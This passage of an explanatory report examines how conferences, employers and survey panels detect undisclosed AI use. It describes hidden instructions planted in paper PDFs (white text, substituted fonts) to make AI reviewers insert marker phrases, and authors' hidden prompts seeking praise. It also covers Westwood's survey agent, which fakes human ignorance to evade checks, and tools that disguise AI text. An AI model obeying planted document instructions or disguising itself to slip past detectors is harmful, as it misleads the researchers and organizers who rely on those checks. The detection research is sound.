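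Some accounts give the subgroup's results as if they applied to everyone. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors and doesn't mention the subgroup. Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) also attributes the effect to the whole group. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports the two results separately.

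The managers who thought a human had written the drafts were in much the same position as a manager whose employee secretly uses an agent. Overall, they reviewed the drafts about as accurately as the managers who thought an AI tool had written them. Hiding the use of an agent may therefore have little effect on how carefully a manager checks a document, although real agents may make different errors from the ones in this test.

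### Monitoring and false accusations

Even a detector that never makes a technical mistake can lead to false accusations. Suppose 400 employees at a company have an unapproved agent on their laptops, and 20 of them let the agent do most of their job. A perfect detector would find all 400 agents. But if managers treated every finding as proof that an employee had handed over their job, they would be wrong about 380 of the 400 people.

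Agent Detector can also report an agent as active when nobody is using it. When run with administrator rights, it found two background services that belong to AI applications and run whether or not anyone opens the applications.

Closer monitoring would settle more cases but intrude further on employees. Continuous recording could catch agents that run between hourly scans. Reading an employee's prompts might show whether she or the agent made the decisions, but could expose private messages and customers' data. Canale and Soulis avoid collecting content, and acknowledge that even hourly reports of which tools are active can add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent.

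The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits this kind of monitoring. Employers need a legal basis and may collect only the data necessary for their purpose. Consent is rarely a suitable basis because employees may not feel free to refuse. French employers must tell staff about monitoring beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council.

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice with the company's AI policy and asks her to acknowledge it. Microsoft's comparable tool searches for known agents without telling the user. A notice is a better response to uncertain evidence, since a false alarm takes only a few seconds of an innocent person's time. The acknowledgement proves little, because any program running under the employee's account could create the same record.

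An employer needs stronger evidence before punishing someone. In Bob's case, the VPN logs were also consistent with a hacker using his account, which would have made him a victim. The contractor's files gave the investigators evidence that Bob had arranged the work himself.

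## Conference peer reviewers who used AI against the rules

In peer review, other experts read a research paper, criticize it and recommend whether a journal or conference should accept it. The process affects careers, funding and what other researchers get to read.

Peer reviewers hold a trusted role because authors show them unpublished work in confidence, usually without learning who they are, and organizers depend on them to have read it. Reviewers also may not pass the job on. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, forbids them from submitting a review written by a student as their own, even after checking it. Most of the reviewers in this section used a chatbot rather than an agent. They uploaded a paper, asked for a review and pasted some or all of the answer into the conference's form. The organizers still had to work out from the submitted review whether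 the reviewer had done the work.

### The hidden-instruction test at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for reviewers in 2026. As ICML set them out, Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review but not to judge the paper. The organizers then hid a test in the papers, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe on the conference's behalf:

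1. The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of these phrases at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF would not see it.
4. They searched each review for the two phrases belonging to that paper.
5. A person checked every match, because a reviewer might have noticed the instruction and mentioned it in the review.

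The test works only if the model follows the instruction to include the phrases. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models did so more than 80 percent of the time.

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who tested several kinds of instruction on older models in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One told the model to begin with an invented citation, such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)", and on average 98.6 percent of the reviews contained it. More than 94 percent of marked reviews kept their mark after a second model paraphrased them. The researchers hid some instructions in white text, and they also used a font that displays different letters from those stored in the file, so a person sees a harmless line about the conference while a model reads the instruction.

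At ICML, the test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. The organizers removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews because more than half of each person's reviews had been flagged. Of the flagged reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other people's papers because they have submitted their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers they were responsible for, about 2 percent of all submissions.

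### Why false accusations were so unlikely

The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases is less than one in ten billion. The chance of a false match is higher, because a person's review may happen to contain several phrases from the dictionary. If a review contains $m$ of the $N$ phrases, the probability that both phrases drawn for that paper are among them is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

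Suppose every review contains eight of the 170,000 phrases. The probability of a false match is then about 1 in 500 million for one review, and about 0.0001 for at least one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A. The number eight is made up, but Agarwal and colleagues also report a probability of 0.0001 for the real test.

This probability depends on the organizers' random draw, not on how a reviewer writes. Rao and colleagues point out that a detector looking for typical AI wording would keep flagging anyone who naturally writes that way. ICML drew new phrases for each paper, so a false match on one paper would not make another more likely. The probability also depends on the size of the dictionary. One scheme that Rao and colleagues tested had only 1,200 possible opening phrases, which could have produced as many as 44 false matches in 53,000 reviews.

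The test produces so few false matches that its precision is close to 100 percent even if AI use is rare. If only one review in a thousand had come from a model that obeyed the instruction, the test would have flagged 53 such reviews and almost certainly no others.

A match shows that someone gave the paper to a language model and that some of the model's output ended up in the review, but not whether the model or the reviewer judged the paper. The organizers could act anyway because the reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all. Everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable, and the rules warned that violators could have their own submissions rejected.

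*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same test flagged about 2.9 percent of the roughly 34,000 reviews under Policy B, or nearly 1,000. ICML punished none of those reviewers. Policy B allowed them to give the submission to a model and have it polish their text, so a match did not prove they had broken a rule.

### What the test missed

The 795 flagged reviews were about 1 percent of all ICML reviews and 1.5 percent of those under Policy A. Both figures are minimums. Agarwal and colleagues say the test was easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who pasted a model's output straight into the form. A reviewer could delete the instruction or rewrite the answer, and the model could ignore the instruction. The method was also publicly known for almost the whole review period.

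After the reviewing ended, Kim and colleagues anonymously surveyed reviewers whom the test had not caught. Of the 732 who said they had worked under Policy A, 165 (22.5 percent) admitted to using a language model. The test had caught 4.6 percent of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under Policy A. If 22.5 percent of the rest used a model, the test found fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke the rule.

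That estimate is rough because a small share of reviewers answered the survey, and winners of reviewing awards were overrepresented. The survey also included milder uses than the test was meant to catch. Among reviewers under both policies who used a model, the most common purposes were editing their own text (73.8 percent) and understanding the paper (66.5 percent).

The organizers could not have spotted the difference from the reviewers' decisions. ICML ran a randomized trial on papers whose authors would accept either policy, moving a tenth of them to Policy A. It accepted 27.0 percent of those papers and 26.5 percent of the rest, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. The trial compared two policies, not human reviews with AI ones, and many reviewers broke both policies. But it suggests that an organization that checks only the results of a job may not notice when people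 start using AI for it.

### Text classifiers and the 21 percent

Classifiers that estimate whether AI wrote a text need no hidden instruction, so anyone can run them on reviews a conference has already published. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) makes its reviews public, and Pangram, a company that sells such a classifier, ran it on the reviews for the 2026 conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the classifier labeled 15,899 of roughly 76,000 reviews (21 percent) as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

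As a control, Pangram ran its classifier on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced them. It labeled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated. Pangram was testing its own product, and Emi's article ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection, but the control is still useful evidence that the classifier rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI writing. Because none of those reviews had been edited with a chatbot, the control doesn't measure how often the classifier mislabels reviews that a person wrote and a model only corrected for spelling and grammar, which ICLR allowed.

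Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They had language models polish 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, expand the main points of those reviews into new ones, or review the same papers from scratch. The table shows how often two commercial classifiers labeled the results "AI" when the researchers used varied models and prompts.

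| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0% | 1.0% |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded by AI from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written by AI from the paper and basic instructions | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Three free classifiers did worse. The best of them, Fast-DetectGPT, caught about 70 percent of the fully AI-generated reviews and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of the polished ones.

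Saha and colleagues had no stake in Pangram's sales, although its academic program supported some of their testing. One of them, Nihar Shah, helped develop the hidden-instruction test, a competing method.

They argue that 21 percent probably overstates how many ICLR reviews were fully AI-generated. Polishing alone can't explain much of it. In their tests, Pangram caught 98.3 percent of fully AI-generated reviews overall. Even if a model had polished every other ICLR review, the correction used earlier for Twitter bots gives

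$$\frac{0.21-0.031}{0.983-0.031}\approx 0.19$$

Reviews that AI expanded from a person's points matter more. A reviewer might read a paper, note four faults and ask a chatbot to turn the notes into paragraphs. Pangram would nearly always label the result fully AI-generated, although the reviewer had made the judgments. Careless polishing also raises the number of reviews labeled "AI". When the researchers gave the model the paper along with the review, or did not tell it to preserve the content, it sometimes added its own points, and Pangram labeled around 20 percent of such reviews "AI".

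Disguising AI text with a commercial "humanizing" tool had mixed effects. Pangram labeled 100 percent of the fully AI-generated reviews "AI" before the tool rewrote them and 44.6 percent afterward, though it labeled most of the rest "mixed". GPTZero wrongly labeled 65.6 percent of the polished reviews "AI" after the tool rewrote them, so a reviewer who used the tool to avoid a false accusation could make one more likely.

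Under a complete ban on AI, a "mixed" label would be enough for a violation, but Pangram labeled 74.7 percent of the polished reviews "human", so a conference using it would miss most light AI use. Under a policy that allows polishing, the conference would wrongly accuse some people. Comparing a review with the reviewer's earlier ones, as authorship verification does with e-mail, would have the same problem with polished text.

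In response, ICLR used classifiers only to select papers and reviews for a closer look. It said it would act only if the senior researchers who oversee reviewers found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. This policy protects careful reviewers from a classifier's mistakes, but it lets through AI-generated reviews that contain no obvious errors.

### How the text window changes the count

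The amount of text a detector classifies at once can greatly change how many documents it flags. NeurIPS encountered this problem when it audited authors instead of reviewers. Its track for position papers, which argue a point of view, required authors to write the text substantially themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. The organizers checked the submissions with Pangram (NeurIPS, 2026).

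Pangram divides a paper into windows of text and flags each one it classifies as at least partly AI-generated. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. Windows normally contain 250 to 350 words, but the organizers also tried windows of about 100 words.

| Paper's score | Share of papers, normal windows | Share of papers, 100-word windows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 70.5% | 62.3% |
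| 90% or more | 42.7% | 12.7% |
| 100% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Suppose a chatbot wrote 100 words of every 300 in a 900-word text, and Pangram flags any window that contains one of those passages. If Pangram divides the text into three windows of 300 words, it flags all three and the score is 100 percent. If it divides the same text into nine windows of 100 words, three of them written by the chatbot, the score is 33 percent.

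Smaller windows also make Pangram miss more AI text. When the organizers had ChatGPT write ten entire papers, all ten scored at least 90 percent with normal windows, seven with 100-word windows, and none with 50-word windows. Some of the fall from 42.7 to 12.7 percent therefore probably came from missed AI text. If Pangram also missed three in ten fully AI-generated submissions, the true share of such submissions would be about 18 percent, but ten papers are too few for a reliable estimate.

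In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram rated a passage of about 300 words from one of his essays 100 percent AI-written, but rated the whole 5,000-word essay, including that passage, 100 percent human-written. It also rated smaller pieces of the passage human-written. He says he used no AI. One extreme case is little evidence of how often this happens, but an accuser who can choose which passage to test has many chances to get a false alarm.

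NeurIPS used the 100-word windows and rejected 178 papers, 18.4 percent of the submissions. For 77 of them, a score of at least 90 percent was enough. Another 79 scored at least 80 percent and had other suspicious features, such as an author who had submitted several papers alone. The other 22 scored at least 50 percent, and their authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it. These counts don't seem to match the table, since 12.7 percent of submissions is about 123 papers, not 77. The organizers may have counted some papers that scored at least 90 percent in the second group.

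They had also tested various uses of AI on ten passages from 2022 papers, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses. That is consistent with the 3 percent error rate that Saha and colleagues found for polished reviews, because at that rate ten passages would produce no errors about three times in four.

Pangram is less likely to misjudge a whole paper than one short review, because it would have to make the same mistake in most of the paper's windows. Saha and colleagues consider this very unlikely if the mistakes are independent. But one author wrote all the windows, and if that author's style resembles a chatbot's, Pangram could make the same mistake in many of them.

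### Version history as evidence

Another 123 papers scored between 80 and 90 percent without further grounds for suspicion. NeurIPS gave their authors until June 15, 2026, to show that they had followed the policy. They had to share an online copy of the paper with its version history, the record that programs such as Google Docs keep of earlier drafts, and identify three versions:

- one from before the AI edits, containing the paper's substance
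- one from just after the largest AI edits
- the paper as submitted

The authors then had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the text afterwards.

Unlike the finished text, version history can show which ideas were in a draft before the AI edits. An author who drafted an argument over three weeks and then had a model rewrite it could be cleared even if Pangram flagged nearly every window. But some honest authors write in programs that keep no such record. NeurIPS said it might accept equivalent evidence, and it placed the burden of proof on authors who had used AI extensively. Version history can also be faked by a person who retypes a chatbot's draft, or by an agent that types it in gradually, with pauses and corrections.

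Keeping drafts could help reviewers too, but a review may be only a few hundred words typed straight into a web form, with no drafts to keep. An account manager's short e-mails may not have drafts either.

### Objections to the hidden instructions

In 2026, NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, and some reviewers found them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who wrote that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called the instructions a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review.

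The instructions also nearly harmed innocent authors. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. When he found an instruction in the first of his eight papers, he assumed the authors had planted it and recommended rejection. He changed his mind after finding another in a second paper and reading about the practice online. His suspicion was reasonable. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that some authors do hide instructions asking AI reviewers for praise. Other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason and never learned of their mistake.

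The NeurIPS organizers replied that they could not discuss the instructions in detail without making them less effective. They said they were writing to every reviewer who noticed an instruction to ask them not to penalize the paper, but this helps only if the reviewer reports it. Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair, defended the method and said he had seen "overwhelming support" for it from researchers tired of pasted AI reviews.

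The NeurIPS test may also have been weaker than ICML's. The Transmitter reports that one of the test's telltale phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write, and Atito saw the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If many papers shared the same common phrases, a reviewer who habitually used them could trigger the test repeatedly. ICML's false positive rate was tiny because the conference drew rare combinations of phrases separately for each paper.

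Publicity makes any version of the test less effective. Some respondents to the ICML survey praised the method but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could avoid it. Others wanted conferences to punish bad reviews instead of trying to detect AI.

### Why reviewers use AI despite a promise

Reviewing takes time and usually pays nothing. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) notes that much of the work falls to graduate students and other early-career researchers. The workload has also grown quickly. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and submissions to AAAI, another AI conference, roughly doubled in a year to nearly 29,000.

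Many reviewers did not volunteer. Requiring authors to review gives conferences enough reviewers for the growing number of papers, but some of those reviewers care mainly about getting their own work published. NeurIPS does not show authors the reviews of their own papers until they have finished reviewing, and it can reject the papers of people who review very badly. These rules give busy authors a strong reason to submit an adequate-looking review on time, and a chatbot can write one in a minute. In the ICML survey, 76.3 percent of the reviewers who used AI said it saved them time. Those who admitted questionable uses often blamed their workload, though some had been unsure where the limits were.

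Hiding AI use also protects reviewers' own papers. A reviewer under Policy A who admitted using a model risked having a submission rejected, while one who rewrote the model's sentences would probably pass the test. Stricter penalties might deter some people, but others would learn to hide their AI use more carefully.

Poor quality may be a weak argument for banning AI reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they constructed. But a reviewer who secretly submits a good AI review has still broken a promise and may have leaked confidential work. The organizers also believe they have an independent expert's opinion when they don't. If three reviewers of a paper use the same model, the organizers may effectively have one opinion instead of three.

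Conferences can prevent some of this rule-breaking by using AI openly. In 2026, AAAI added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. NeurIPS designed an experiment that let reviewers consult a language model inside the conference's reviewing system for some papers but not others, so organizers could study how they used it. Providing such a tool gives reviewers less reason to upload papers elsewhere, but Kim and colleagues warn that it can't ensure reviewers use only the approved tool.

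## Paid survey panels: how many respondents are AI agents

Psychologists, economists and pollsters get much of their data from people who answer questions online, often for a dollar or two. Platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) give these workers accounts and track what share of each worker's submissions researchers have approved. Some researchers admit only workers with an approval rate above 98 percent, so a record of approved work is worth money. If a worker lets an AI agent answer surveys through their account, that record can get the agent admitted.

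Since late 2025, researchers have studied both whether AI agents can complete surveys unnoticed and whether they are doing so. Journalists often treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second.

### What Westwood's agent could do

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini. For each survey, the agent received an invented person's age, education, income, party and other traits, and it remembered its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. When posing as an 88-year-old grandmother, for example, it reported having had three children but spending no time at children's sports, because hers were grown.

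Westwood tested the agent on attention checks, questions that show whether a respondent is reading, such as an instruction to select a particular answer. The agent took each of 20 checks 300 times and made 10 errors in the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. Accounts of the experiment give different numbers of trials because the paper also reports 6,700 trials and 43,800 "distinct evaluations" for the whole study, which included opinion questions with no right answer.

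The agent also hid its abilities by declining 97.7 percent of "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. It feigned ignorance of geography less well, naming 74.8 percent of state capitals correctly, which Westwood calls unrealistically high for a typical person.

404 Media's headline, *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, overstates the experiment's results. Westwood had built software that moves the mouse and types like a person but left it out of the main tests to save time, so the 99.8 percent figure doesn't measure how well the agent would avoid detectors that record typing and mouse movements. Westwood also doesn't claim that agents dominate survey panels.

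The agent also didn't have to keep an account on a panel. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026), which the journal PNAS rejected, argues that keeping an account is much harder than completing one survey. Platforms such as Prolific check identities and devices and compare a worker's behavior across many surveys, so a fake worker would need a credible history.

That is a good argument against invented workers but a weaker one against delegation, because a real worker who delegates to an AI agent already has the history. People can also buy accounts that come with a history. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk worker IDs.

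### How often agents turned up

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their main detector was an automated check of the software environment in which each respondent took the survey. The check looks for signs such as automated scripts, AI-driven browser tools and unusual navigation, according to Verasight (2026), one of the panel companies in the study. The researchers also used six behavioral measures, including mouse movement.

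Gordon and colleagues flagged between 11 and 16 percent of respondents on MTurk and 1 percent or fewer on every other platform. The MTurk figure probably doesn't measure how many respondents were AI agents. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while the three AI chatbots they tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers think most of the flagged responses came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades.

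Prolific funded the study, created the main detector and was one of the platforms studied. Two of the authors, including Gordon, work there, and a third used to advise the company, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The other authors said Prolific had not paid them. Westwood had declined an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said nobody could verify the findings, because the company hadn't given outside researchers access to its detector.

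In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon complains in turn that Westwood hasn't shared his agent's full code, and invites him to run the agent against Prolific's checks. Westwood withheld the scripts that enter answers into a survey because others could misuse them. Outsiders have neither the scripts nor the detector, so they can't test one against the other.

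### What no false alarms in 124 people can show

Before the main study, Prolific tested its detector on five AI agents and 124 people. The agents were versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and one that Prolific's own engineers had designed to avoid detection (Gordon 2026, *Authenticity checks*). Each agent completed the survey 25 times. The detector caught all 125 agent runs and flagged none of the people.

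A detector with a false positive rate of $f$ has a probability of $(1-f)^{124}$ of flagging none of 124 people. The highest rate that would still give it a 5 percent chance of doing so is

$$f=1-0.05^{1/124}\approx 0.024$$

The pilot result is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.4 percent. If agents make up 1 percent of respondents and the detector catches them all, its precision at that rate would be

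$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.024}\approx 0.30$$

Only three flags in ten would be correct.

The main study provides better evidence about false positives than the pilot. If the detector wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of people, it would have flagged more than 2 percent of respondents on almost every platform, but outside MTurk it flagged 1 percent or fewer. Its false positive rate on those platforms was therefore probably no higher than about 1 percent, though all the flags it raised there could be mistakes.

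Missed agents are a bigger concern for the study's conclusion. The 125 runs came from only five agents, and repeated runs of one agent are likely to leave similar traces, so a detector that catches all five could still consistently miss a different agent.

The pilot also compared Prolific's detector with checks that other researchers can use. The last column shows their precision if 1 percent of respondents are agents.

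| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 19% |
| reCAPTCHA score in the survey software Qualtrics | 96% | 7% | 12% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 3% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2% |

These figures may be optimistic, because the people in the pilot were Prolific workers with the highest approval ratings. Newcomers might trigger more false alarms.

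CloudResearch, another panel company, announced a $50,000 contest between agents and detectors that could provide a larger test, with MIT as the independent judge. Slides published by Quirk's (2026) describe a blind test with 500 people and 500 runs of each agent, in which false alarms count as much as missed agents. A detector that flagged none of the 500 people would probably have a false positive rate below 0.6 percent. To be confident that 90 percent of flags were correct when 1 percent of respondents are agents, the judges would need to test about 2,700 people with no false alarms.

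### A second count on seven platforms

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured false positives by having 211 people take their survey in person. They kept the five of 12 tests that rarely flagged these people but often caught commercial agents. One test looked for inhuman typing, one was a reverse shibboleth, and two used hidden instructions, as the conferences did with peer reviewers. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector.

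Every commercial agent that worked from simple instructions failed at least one of the five tests, as did 2.4 percent of the people tested in person. That percentage happens to match the upper limit from Prolific's pilot.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
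| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The correction used earlier for Twitter bots lowers Prolific's 6.0 percent to 3.7 percent. Even that may be too high, because people at home can fail by looking up an answer or pasting one from a chatbot, and the people tested in person had little chance to do either. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant.

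Zhang and colleagues also invited outside experts to build agents that could pass their tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey. A seventh designer, who knew every test and could practice on the survey, built an agent that was never caught, though it didn't try to get past reCAPTCHA. This agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Westwood had estimated that his agent could complete a typical survey for about 5 cents and earn $1.50.

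An agent was also harder to detect when a person helped it. The tests flagged only two-thirds of the runs in which a person helped Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure.

The suspected AI responses changed the survey's results. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average on MTurk was 2.33, far above the 0.86 of the in-person group. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

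### Agents that cost almost nothing to run

The cost of running AI agents may not protect surveys for long. For *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each take a survey 40 times in January and February 2026. Three agents used freely available models on the researchers' own computer, so each survey cost only electricity, though the computer needed a powerful graphics card. The agents with usage fees cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey.

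No single check caught all nine agents, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught none. reCAPTCHA flagged Browser Use and Manus in every run but never flagged Perplexity's Comet. A check that recorded attempts to paste text caught Comet and ChatGPT's agent every time but none of the others. One hidden instruction caught all five agents that ran on an open-source program but none of the four commercial products.

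Each agent failed at least one check, so combining checks would help, but each additional check can also wrongly flag more people. Rilla and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to written answers, where the agents differed from people more than they did in timing or ratings. Their analysis compared the average answers of agents and people, so it doesn't show how reliably a single respondent's answers would reveal an agent. The researchers also hadn't trained any of the agents to write like survey respondents.

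### Workers who ask a chatbot for some of the answers

Many workers who use AI do only part of a survey with it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured this without relying on a detector. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, covering 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. They then:

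1. matched the times of ChatGPT messages with the times when each worker was doing a study, which left 12,564 submissions
2. had a language model read those messages and judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer
3. checked a sample of 100 submissions by hand, agreeing with the model on 88.

ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 percent, and the share did not rise detectably over more than three years. Although 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once, the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, so someone could use ChatGPT several times and still have done almost all of them unaided.

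Just 21 of the 408 workers, about 5 percent, accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, while the other 387 workers averaged fewer than seven. Checking a worker's record across many studies could therefore reveal more than checking each answer separately.

Researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, compared with 99.7 percent of the others. Where the instructions clearly banned AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions with a payment decision, and researchers had approved all 60. More than half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed formats, but Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers covers only open-ended questions.

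The true rate among these workers could be higher, since 76.5 percent of them also used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues didn't have. Workers also had to agree to share their histories, and of 2,884 who were eligible, 767 donated their ChatGPT records and 425 later added their Prolific records. Someone who uses ChatGPT for most surveys has a good reason to refuse, and missing even a few such people could noticeably lower the estimate, because 21 workers account for most of the total. However, choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate compared with Prolific as a whole.

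Sehgal and colleagues separately surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11 percent said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Other workers saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so no one had to say whether they had used AI. Some lists included a statement about using AI, and comparing the average counts with and without it gave an estimate of 14 percent.

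Both figures look low. About 63 percent of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, and 68 percent of the donors had used it on a study. If the weekly users had done so at the same rate as the donors, at least 43 percent of all workers would have used it on a study. The donors may not be typical, but some workers have probably forgotten brief uses of AI or preferred not to mention them.

### Why the estimates range from 1 to 84 percent

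*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports much higher rates in a survey about drones and privacy, conducted in July and August 2025. The researchers flagged respondents who copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted text at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8 percent of 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7 percent of 49 on MTurk.

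The Prolific figure represents only four people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent. On MTurk, 41 percent of respondents had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of them were working together. Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used AI, but when asked whom they would invite to dinner, 16 of 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other respondents. The researchers saw no browser agents, which weren't widely available at the time.

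| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents with signs of automation | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five tests | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents who pasted repeatedly or admitted AI use | 8% | 83.7% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions that used ChatGPT for an answer | 1.00% | Not studied |

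As with the estimates of Twitter bots, much of the variation comes from what each study counted. A worker who pastes three answers from ChatGPT would count in Xu and Malkin's study, but Prolific's detector would detect no automation. Looser definitions give even higher figures. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45 percent of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open-ended question, though some of them may only have been looking up a word.

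AI use also varies with the task. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported AI use at nearly one third in online work that involves a lot of text. Sehgal and colleagues' average covers more than 127,000 studies, many of which gave workers little reason to use a chatbot.

None of these results suggests that agents already complete a large share of surveys on Prolific. MTurk is much less reliable, but its problems include scripts and organized human fraud as well as AI. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

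### What each side gains by not looking

Workers have little reason to admit using AI, since they can lose an account and its earnings if caught and will almost certainly be paid if they stay quiet. Xu and Malkin told respondents that their answer to a question about AI use wouldn't affect their pay, but all 150 on Prolific denied using it, including the few the researchers had flagged.

Panel companies sell access to people, so finding agents among their respondents is bad for business. Prolific has advertised "100% human" participants. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, its chief executive, Bradley (2026), promises to pay customers twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected. This gives Prolific a reason to keep agents out, but the company loses money directly only when an agent is detected.

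Companies have a reason to look for AI agents among their respondents when they expect to compare well with their competitors. Bradley uses the Prolific-funded study to argue that a good response costs $8.26 from panels that manage their own workers and $74.43 from survey marketplaces. Verasight advertises that two studies found "near zero evidence" of AI agents among its respondents. The second appears to be the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 8.6 percent of Verasight's respondents failed a test, significantly more than in the in-person group.

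Researchers who check closely for AI agents may have to discard responses, pay for replacements and argue with workers. They may also lose a result they wanted. Westwood gave his agent an experiment on whether people are less willing to support a military strike against a democracy than against a non-democracy. When the target was a democracy, the agent guessed the researchers' hypothesis in 84.7 percent of trials. Its support for a strike was 34 percentage points lower for a democracy than for a non-democracy, compared with a difference of about 9 points in an earlier study with people.

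Even a small share of agents could change a poll's result if someone gave them all the same goal. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average, so 1 percent would be about 16 respondents. But agents whose owners only wanted the payment would have no reason to favor the same candidate.

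## Laws that require AI to identify itself

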